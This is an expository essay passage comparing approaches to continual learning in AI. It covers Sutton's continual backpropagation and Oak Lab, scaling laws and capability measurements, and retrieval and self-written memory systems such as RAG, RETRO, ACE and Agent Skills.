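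Sutton and his co-authors demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, using 600 small pictures of each, and tested it on 100 others of each. They then gave the same network a new pair, and repeated this for thousands of tasks. Forgetting could not lower the scores, because each test covered only the current pair. Accuracy still fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels, does about as well, so the deep network had lost the benefit of its extra layers.

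A network starts with random weights, so its hidden units, which do the calculations between input and output, respond to many different things. Training relies on this variety but also reduces it. For example, some units stop responding to any input, and in a common type of network they can't recover because gradient descent no longer changes their weights.

Continual backpropagation restores the variety a little at a time. After each ordinary training update, the program scores every hidden unit by multiplying the recent strength of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. It then replaces the lowest-scoring units, a tiny fraction of the total. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's answers. The program also protects new units from replacement for a while, since they all start with low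 scores. In a layer of 512 units, a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update means one new unit about every 200 updates.

Dohare and colleagues found that this robustly solved the problem in their image experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment. Pulling all the weights gently towards zero during training also reduced the loss considerably, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the problem exists than that it needs this particular solution.

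Later work has tried to explain the loss of plasticity and to treat it together with forgetting. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites dormant units and the curvature of the loss function among the explanations. The method in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) makes small changes to the weights that matter most and larger, partly random changes to the others. Deep networks also often become unstable when they learn from each moment of experience once and then discard it. The stream-x algorithms introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* can learn this way in simulated robots and Atari games. This work is a long way from large language models. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could not just switch an existing model to the new algorithms and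 would have to train a new one from scratch. Sutton said he hoped to have the combined method working in the next couple of years.

### What Oak Lab is trying to build

Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes the launch post, in which Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". He told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting was "totally curable". His cure combines new random units, as in continual backpropagation, with a separate step size for every weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights.

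The network has to learn the step sizes too. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD does this with a rule that, in simplified form, is:

log αᵢ ← log αᵢ + μ · δ · xᵢ · hᵢ

Here αᵢ is the step size of weight i, δ is the error, xᵢ is the weight's input, hᵢ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes, and μ sets how fast step sizes adapt. A weight's step size grows when the error keeps pushing the weight in the same direction and shrinks when the pushes alternate, as they do when the input is noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, which reports that in the lab's own tests, a neural-network version of its method learned the real pattern while standard gradient descent fit the noise.

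The two-weight model from earlier shows why the cure needs both parts. Its starting weights (1, 1) solve task A, where the input (1, 1) should give 2. In task B, (1, 0) should give 0. Separate step sizes alone can't help here, because only w1 affects task B, and any change to w1 spoils task A. Suppose the program happens to add a unit that outputs 1 when the second input is 0, and 0 when it is 1. If w1 has a step size near zero and the new unit's weight has a step size of one half, the new weight goes from 0 to −0.5, then to −0.75, and approaches −1. The model now solves task B, and its answer to task A is still 2. This worked because the program happened to add the right unit and w1 already had a small step size. Sutton and Javed have yet to show that both happen reliably in a large network, so "totally curable" is a strong claim.

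Continual learning in deep networks is only the second of twelve steps in the Alberta Plan, a research programme Sutton helped set out in 2022. Much of the rest is about abstraction. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes a cycle of five stages. For instance, a robot in an office building might construct a feature that registers whether the lift has arrived, without being told that lifts matter. It would set itself the subtask of making the lift arrive, learn to do so by pressing the button and waiting, and learn to predict how long that takes. It could then plan a trip to the fifth floor with "call the lift" as a single step.

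Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, without storing or replaying data. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, because just storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects hardware to improve a hundredfold over five to ten years and infers that the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts now. At his assumed rate of one doubling every 18 months, a hundredfold improvement takes the full ten years, and five years gives only a tenfold one.

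### Observation, action and a controller

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, also thinks AI systems should learn from the world as children do, but he proposes a different design. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) divides learning into two systems. System A learns by observation. Between six and nine months, for example, babies get better at telling human faces apart and lose the ability to tell monkeys' faces apart. System B learns by action, as when a child learns to walk.

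Learning by observation (System A) and learning by action (System B) each make up for a weakness in the other. Trial and error is slow because there are so many possible actions, and System A can narrow the search by describing the situation compactly and predicting what an action will do. Observation alone can't easily separate causes from coincidences, and System B can help by acting and seeing what changes. Language models learn in both ways, through pretraining and then reinforcement learning, but engineers decide the order.

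Dupoux and colleagues propose replacing the engineers with a controller called System M. It would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and switch the agent between watching, acting, planning and replaying memories. An AI video editor with such a controller might study past episodes until it could predict the producer's cuts, try a cut of its own, and go back to the episodes if the producer rejected it.

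The controller would not learn during the agent's life. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would run many simulated lives and adjust each agent's starting settings, including its controller, according to how well the agents did. This would take a huge amount of computation, because each life gives the outer process only one data point. A million lives of a million learning steps each would take a trillion steps. Dupoux and colleagues call the proposal a blueprint and think that broad autonomous learning is probably decades away.

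Sutton would object to several parts of this design, including its fixed controller, because every component of his own architecture keeps learning. Dupoux and colleagues also give the agent a memory of past episodes to replay, which Oak Lab wants to do without. Their design needs fast, realistic simulators and people to design the measure of success, so it would depend on the kind of human work that Javed wants to remove. On the other hand, animals are born with evolved ways of learning, and Sutton's agent would have to discover more of these itself.

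The two sides also disagree about what existing AI systems can do. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no AI system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he said there might be a counterexample. Dupoux and colleagues cite MuZero as one. This DeepMind system, which Silver worked on, learned its own simulation of Go and video games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

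### Starting without human text

The most general AI systems so far have all started from human text, and a rough calculation suggests why. An untrained language model that chooses at random among 50,000 tokens has about one chance in 10^47 of producing a particular ten-token answer. If pretraining raises the probability of each correct token to one half, the chance rises to one in 1,024. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, so the untrained model would produce effectively no correct answers to reinforce. Sutton's agents would get more feedback, because they would also learn at every moment by predicting what happens next. They would still have to rediscover much that people have already written down.

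In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the interview, Patel argues that Sutton draws too sharp a line between imitation and reinforcement learning, which Patel considers continuous and complementary. A model that predicts the next token also makes a guess and receives feedback on how good it was. Pretraining can therefore give an agent initial abilities that it can then improve through experience.

Silver replies that human data was a shortcut. Folha de Pernambuco's Portuguese-language article *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that, in an interview with *Wired*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. He thereby acknowledges that human data was useful, but the comparison doesn't show that anyone can now do without it. Even AlphaProof, the mathematics system to which Silver contributed, combined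 AlphaZero's method with a pretrained language model.

Sutton and Javed are more open to prior knowledge than their reputation suggests. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that people will one day copy a trained agent and let the copy continue learning. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, provided that the model keeps learning afterwards, which is close to Patel's position. His distinctive claim is that a model must use the new algorithms from the start, so that it learns how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. A developer could test this by training two models on the same text, one with the new algorithms and one without, and then giving each a long stream of work from a single user.

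Javed expects early versions of the new approach to perform worse than existing models, and thinks large companies are too tied to their products to accept that. He may be right, but the same argument could excuse poor results for years. So far, systems that learned without human examples have reached a superhuman level only in games. When Huang raised Cursor's Tab, Javed counted it and Composer as examples of continual learning, though he called the method inefficient. Both are language models that learned from human-written code before they learned from their users.

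## The case for scaling models whose weights stay fixed

Sutton and Javed would do away with a training phase that ends at release. The large AI companies are spending heavily on that phase, hoping that a model that learns enough before release won't need to change its weights afterwards. Their confidence comes largely from the finding that a model's loss falls predictably as its size and training data grow.

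### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the regularity its best-known form in 2022, after training more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, such as the name a novelist will give a new character. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

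The constants DeepMind first published were slightly off. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published curve fitted it badly. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The first row below applies these values to Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test its findings, and each later row multiplies both N and D by ten.

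| Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so each row needs a hundred times the computation of the one before. Moving from the first row to the second lowers the predicted loss by 0.088, and moving to the third lowers it by only another 0.039. The original constants predict a first drop of 0.123, so the correction reduces the predicted benefit of scaling.

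A fall of 0.088 in the loss can reflect a large improvement on a few tokens, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy. The loss would fall by that much if the model's probability for the correct token rose from 1 per cent to 81 per cent on 2 per cent of tokens and its predictions for the rest stayed the same. Those tokens might be the answers to sums or the last steps of arguments. The law doesn't predict which tokens will improve, so it predicts the loss far better than it predicts what a model will be able to do.

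It also assumes a fixed recipe and a fixed kind of data, and both have improved. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those years, better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a commercial model uses, so the split may differ at full scale.

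### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can also turn computing power into ability without changing the weights after release, either by doing more reinforcement learning before release or by letting the model reason for longer when someone uses it. Longer reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens allow more computation. A model may not be able to multiply 27 by 43 in one step, but it can write down 27 × 40 = 1,080 and 27 × 3 = 81 and then add the results. It can also detect a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning makes the model use these methods more often.

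OpenAI demonstrated both effects in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved about 12 per cent of the problems on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each problem, and 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Its accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used, both for training and for reasoning, so each equal gain required several times as much computing power as the last.

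### Why learning before release might be enough

The economic argument for fixed weights is that a developer pays for training once and users benefit billions of times. A training run that costs a billion dollars adds ten cents to the cost of each of ten billion answers. By the same reasoning, slow learning can be acceptable. Suppose a model needs k times as much practice as a person to learn a skill that n workers use. Each worker has to learn it separately, but the developer trains the model only once, so the model needs less practice in total whenever n is greater than k. If k is 1,000 and 100,000 tax preparers use the skill, the model needs a hundredth of their combined practice.

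Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both researchers at Anthropic, made a strong version of this argument to Patel in May 2025. They expected companies to automate white-collar work within about five years "even if AI progress totally stalls", in Bricken's words, because the work is so valuable that it would pay to collect data on each kind of job and train a model on it. Their claim is about AGI defined by output, since a model that has to be taught each job separately lacks a general ability to learn new jobs. The argument is also much weaker for skills that few jobs share, such as knowing one producer's taste in silences, where n is 1 and any k above 1 is too high.

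Defenders of fixed weights answer that a model can pick up such skills in context. Training produces this ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, which GPT-2 could not do reliably. Developers can also train in-context learning directly, as Duan and colleagues did with small networks in 2016. For the interview show, a developer might simulate a thousand producers with different tastes, have the model edit ten episodes for each, and score only the tenth. To score well, the model would have to work out each producer's taste from the comments on the first nine. Its weights would then hold a procedure for learning tastes, and they could stay fixed when the model works with the real producer.

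Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relied on this kind of adaptation when Patel questioned him in February 2026. He thought continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier, because models could cover most of what a job requires by generalising from pretraining and reinforcement learning and by learning in context. He pointed out that a million tokens is a lot of experience. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about fifty hours to get through that much. He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

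By the same arithmetic, someone who did nothing but read for eight hours a day would get through about 21 million tokens in a six-month contract of 130 working days. A whole contract of purely textual work would therefore fit in a window ten to twenty times as large as the larger ones of early 2026. Amodei regards lengthening windows as an engineering problem, both in training models on long inputs and in serving them to users. But after windows grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 in 2020 to a million in 2024, the larger ones had reached only one to two million two years later, partly because long contexts take up so much memory. A window that could hold the interview show's 260 million tokens of footage is much further off.

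Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in August 2025 on Interconnects, Lambert's site. He agreed that models don't learn as people do but argued that they don't have to. In his view, if a system gathers enough context about a job and reasons over it well, its user will hardly be able to tell the result from learning. One commenter on the essay attributed part of the disagreement to terminology, because what Lambert describes is closer to in-context learning.

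Amodei also argues from history. Critics used to say that language models could handle syntax but would never grasp meaning, and he recalls such barriers dissolving in what he calls the "big blob of compute" as models were scaled up. One example is the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed such sentences in 2011 as a test of real understanding, since changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer. By about 2020, language models were getting around 90 per cent of them right, without any component designed for the purpose.

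This record is a good reason to doubt claims that a gap is permanent, but it is less help in deciding whether this particular gap will close. People remember the barriers that fell and tend to forget those that remain, such as models' tendency to invent facts. Human text also contains an enormous amount of evidence about what fits into what but none about how this producer likes a silence to end, so a larger model could learn that only from the producer.

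### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks for AI models tend to saturate within one to three years, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Its Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks. The index treats a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from all the scores at once. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they were never evaluated on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks used.

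The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis found that progress has been 90 per cent faster since April 2024. Several changes came within a few months of each other, including greater use of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power at the time of use, so the index can't be used to separate their effects. Epoch AI found no acceleration, however, on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

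METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon first seemed to double every seven months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

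Small gains in reliability can greatly lengthen the horizon. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of getting through 693. Steady progress in training could therefore produce the exponential growth on METR's chart without any new kind of ability.

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the set. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR said its current tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours, so the chart became least informative as horizons approached the length of a real project.

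The kind of task matters as much as its length. Lee points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that are easy to check, whereas at work people often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree about whether someone did it well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's site, compares METR's chart with OpenAI's figures for the research tasks its staff give to models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The agreement between Epoch's index and METR's chart is also weaker evidence than it might be, since both draw on checkable tasks of the sort that companies use in reinforcement learning.

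A model could complete a 200-hour programming task by applying what it knew at the start and be no better at the next one, so the ability to complete long tasks isn't evidence of learning.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

Neither Epoch nor METR can separate the effect of pretraining from everything that follows it. Data that OpenAI published with Pachocki's essay make this possible, because they cover 13 base models, which have been through pretraining only. OpenAI measured each model's log-perplexity, or average loss per token, on a fixed sample of its own code that was kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76. These scores mean that the typical probability each model gave to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean) was 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking mathematical results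 began once OpenAI had upgraded to the later model.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss series for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, would take nearly three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

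Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on his post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

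Critics who thought in 2025 that pretraining had stopped producing gains were therefore half right about OpenAI. Its base models had barely improved, but reinforcement learning was making much better use of them. This is encouraging for proponents of fixed weights, because one method of scaling kept improving capabilities while another stalled, and the stalled method later recovered. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as proof that pretraining never plateaued. But he would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power instead of dates, and without that plot nobody can tell whether the models follow a scaling law like Hoffmann's.

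Explanations of the 2026 drop differ in what they imply for 2027. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to AI doing research, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the drop needs no special explanation. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in quick succession. A company can catch up like that only once, so the seven-fold rate would not last. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has also raised the worry that the curve's shape could be partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data.

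Nobody knows the value of E for OpenAI's code, either. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the loss that could be removed if E is 0.6, but only a quarter if E is 0.3. With the exponents from DeepMind's models, which may not apply to code, the fall would correspond to about 40 times as much effective computing power in the first case and about five times in the second.

Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a problem for the strongest scaling argument. Its proponents can point out that in-context learning, productive chains of reasoning and new mathematics each appeared as the loss fell, and hope that the ability to learn a job will be next, but they cannot tell from the loss curve at what loss to expect it.

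### Chips, power and text

Scaling can't continue indefinitely, and much of the growth so far has come from spending that can't keep rising at the same rate. Sevilla and colleagues estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that companies could probably run a training job of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of the decade, about 10,000 times the estimated number used to train GPT-4. They expected electricity and chip supply to be the tightest constraints, with single sites drawing one to five gigawatts.

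Existing models are far below that size. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less. If Sevilla and colleagues are right, the number of training operations could grow at least 2,000-fold from that level by 2030. By the corrected scaling law, a 2,000-fold increase would cut the removable part of the loss to about a quarter of its current value.

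Text would run short sooner. The most efficient way to use 2,000 times the computing power is to raise N and D by about 45 times each, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 450 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for repeated use of good material, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Adding weights can make up for missing data only up to a point. In the table's first row, the data penalty for 1.4 trillion tokens is 0.075, and it would stay that high even if the model were infinitely large.

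However, developers can get more from each token. The twelvefold saving that Patel and Han attribute to data came from wider collection and better filtering, at least in small models. Reinforcement learning also generates new data, because a model can make many attempts at a problem and a checker can pick out the ones that succeeded. Both approaches work better for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, than for work whose results are slow to appear or hard to judge.

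### The rising price of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it started small. If it takes up 1 per cent of the training budget, a company can do ten times as much of it and spend only 9 per cent more in total. If it already takes up half, the same increase makes the whole run five and a half times as expensive. Some of the fast progress since 2024 may have come from the period when scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost.

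The record of individual companies fits that suspicion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous commentator, breaks Epoch's index down by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Neither company sped up a second time. Large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic, would explain both changes. So far, though, both companies have kept their faster pace.

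Reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as tasks get longer. A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took ten thousand tokens or ten million. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average verdict carries only about 0.011 bits, because nearly all the verdicts are fails. Ord estimated in 2025, from OpenAI's charts, that reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more computing power to achieve the same improvement that longer reasoning achieved with 100 times more.

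Better pretraining reduces this problem. If a stronger base model succeeds at the same task once in ten attempts, each verdict carries 0.47 bits, about forty times as much. The 2026 fall in loss could therefore let reinforcement learning work with fewer attempts, as well as giving it a better model to start from. Developers can also score the stages of a long task separately, for instance by running a program's tests as the model writes each part.

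Longer reasoning also has a running cost, which users pay with every task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this cost does not account for most of the recent gains. A commenter on the post suggests checking whether the cost of a task doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can do. Only then would models cost more than before for an hour's worth of human work, which would mean that companies are buying longer horizons with more expensive answers.

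A job like the interview editor's would be among the most expensive to train for. Each attempt at the contract covers 26 episodes and ends with one verdict, on whether the firm would hire the editor again. To run thousands of attempts, developers would need simulated producers and viewers, which they would have to build before they knew what any real producer wanted.

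## The case for retrieval and external memory

The retrieval and memory approach relies on a model's weights for general ability and on an outside store for recent, local or private information. For example, a developer cannot train a model in advance on the tastes of a producer it has never met, but a harness can record them once the job begins. The simplest systems only read from the store, while in the versions that spread in 2025 and 2026, the model also writes to it.

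### Fetching a passage before answering

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model reads passages retrieved from an external collection. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A small neural network called an encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates, so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. A second encoder did the same for each question. The program scored each passage by multiplying its vector by the question's vector, number by number, and adding up the results. It then gave each of the five or ten highest-scoring passages to a language model along with the question.

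The passages may point to different answers, so the system weighs them:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and z is a passage. p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives the passage, and p(y|x, z) is the probability the model gives the answer, given the question and that passage. The sum covers only the passages the program kept.

Suppose the AI editor of the interview show wants to know whether a guest's caption should include her title, and each vector has only two numbers. The question's vector is (2, 1). A recent note against titles is (1, 1), an old note about a professor who wanted hers is (1, 0), and a note about music is (0, 1). The notes score 3, 2 and 1, and the program keeps the top two. To turn those two scores into probabilities, it raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. If the model gives "no title"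 a probability of 0.9 given the recent note and 0.2 given the old one, the overall probability is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.71. If the producer corrects the old note so that it also leads to 0.9, the overall probability rises to 0.9 without any training.

Most later systems skip the weighted sum. They put all the passages in the context window together and leave the model to reconcile them.

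Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model to work with the store, but afterwards they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the store alone. They built one store from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked about 82 political offices that had changed hands in between. The system named 68 per cent of the 2018 office-holders correctly with the 2018 store, but only 4 per cent with the 2016 store. Lewis and colleagues also stress that people can read and edit this kind of memory, which they can't do with weights.

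### A store in place of weights

Larger models do better partly because they do more computation per token and partly because they memorise more. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. Their model, RETRO, processes text in chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it retrieves similar ones from a store of nearly two trillion tokens and uses them, and the text that followed them, to predict the next chunk. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, with a twenty-fifth as many weights.

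That comparison overstates the store's benefit, because GPT-3 had trained on only 300 billion tokens, very few for its size. By the corrected scaling law, a model with about 25 billion weights and no store could have matched GPT-3's loss if it had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla did. Better training alone could therefore have cut the number of weights by a factor of seven. The fairer comparison is with the ordinary models that Borgeaud and colleagues trained. Compared with those, retrieval helped about as much as a tenfold increase in weights, and the benefit stayed about the same from 150 million weights to 7 billion.

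Some of RETRO's gain came from copying, because a system that can search two trillion tokens can find passages that resemble the test. Borgeaud and colleagues removed close duplicates, but still found that both copying and more general use of the retrieved text contributed. RETRO is good evidence that a store of text can replace weights that hold facts, but much weaker evidence about reasoning, because predicting ordinary text heavily rewards recall. Borgeaud and colleagues presented retrieval as a "complementary path" to scaling.

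### Notes that a model writes for itself

RETRO's store held text that people had written before the model was built. An agent needs to add what it learns as it works, and the obvious way is to have the model rewrite its notes after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. In a test on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email and other everyday apps, the model's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 rewrites, and its accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Patel complained of a milder form of it in Claude Code's summaries.

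Their own method, ACE, keeps the notes as a playbook of separate short items, each holding one strategy, fact or common mistake, and never lets the model rewrite them all at once. The model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it. The Reflector works out what went right or wrong in the attempt, and the Curator turns those lessons into a few new or revised items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, updates a count of how often each item has been helpful or harmful, and removes near-duplicates. One item for the interview show might read "leave guests' titles out of captions; helpful 6, harmful 0".

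Zhang and colleagues used the same model in all three roles in their main tests, so the improvement they report did not come from a stronger model's advice. A long playbook also costs less to use than its length suggests. The model has to take it into account every time, but the provider can store and reuse the computation for text that hasn't changed. In one test with GPT-5.1, stored computation covered 91.8 per cent of the input and cut the input cost by 82.6 per cent.

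ACE follows a fixed routine for taking notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise the routine as well as the notes, so the system learns how to keep notes for each kind of task. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, which suggests that the best length depends on the task.

### Procedures in folders

Notes can also hold procedures. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder with a file of instructions and, if needed, further documents and programs. The harness loads only the skill's name and a short description when a session starts. If the model judges the skill relevant, it opens the instructions, then any other files they mention that it needs. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents, the instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so a model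 that only has to read a PDF doesn't load them. The folder also contains a program that lists a form's fields, and the model can run it without reading its code.

A hundred skills of 5,000 tokens each would take up half a million tokens, but their descriptions, at 50 tokens each, take up only 5,000. Anthropic infers that the amount of material in a skill is "effectively unbounded", but the number of skills is still limited because their descriptions have to fit in the context window. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), people have published a million skills. At 50 tokens each, their descriptions would need 50 million tokens, so someone or something still has to choose which skills to install.

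By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and Cursor, had adopted the skills format, and users had installed skills nearly 280 million times. Firms evidently find it convenient to give models written procedures, but these figures don't measure how much the models learn from their own work. People wrote the early skills, but Anthropic already suggested asking Claude to record its successful methods and common mistakes in a skill, and hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

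### Forgetting without changing a weight

Storing lessons outside the weights prevents catastrophic forgetting in the network, but the whole system can still get worse at old tasks. Suppose an interview show's producer asks for tighter cuts in a short clip, and the model saves the note "remove every silence longer than two seconds" to its memory. When it edits the next long interview, it follows the note and removes the pause after the most difficult question. The model would have edited that interview well a week earlier, even though its weights haven't changed since.

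Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this harness-level forgetting. In the notation for updates from earlier, their system computes U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), and s has four parts: the templates that turn a request into a task, the memory of past work, the collection of tools and skills, and the router that chooses among them. After each round of work, the model proposes changes to s. The system keeps a proposed change only if it passes three tests:

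- Performance on the current task improves by at least a set amount.
- The number of old test cases that the system used to get right and now gets wrong stays within a limit, B.
- The new harness still produces valid output, such as answers in the right format and permitted uses of tools.

The model can't see the old test cases while it proposes changes, so it can't write notes that merely pass them. In an experiment on four question-answering tasks in sequence, average forgetting was 0.39 per cent when B was zero and 3.45 per cent when there was no limit. Some forgetting remained even when B was zero because the old test cases were only a sample. Allowing one old case to fail gave the best final accuracy, so a little forgetting was worth accepting. Networks that learn in their weights face the same trade-off. Storing the lessons externally doesn't remove it, but makes it easier to manage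 because the system can test a change and discard it without altering the weights.

### Whether a frozen model with a notebook is a learner

Advocates of this route can argue that such a system is already a continual learner. It meets a situation, records a lesson and acts differently next time. To anyone who sees only its behaviour, it makes no difference whether the lesson changed θ or s. Similarly, installing a program lets a computer do something new without changing its processor.

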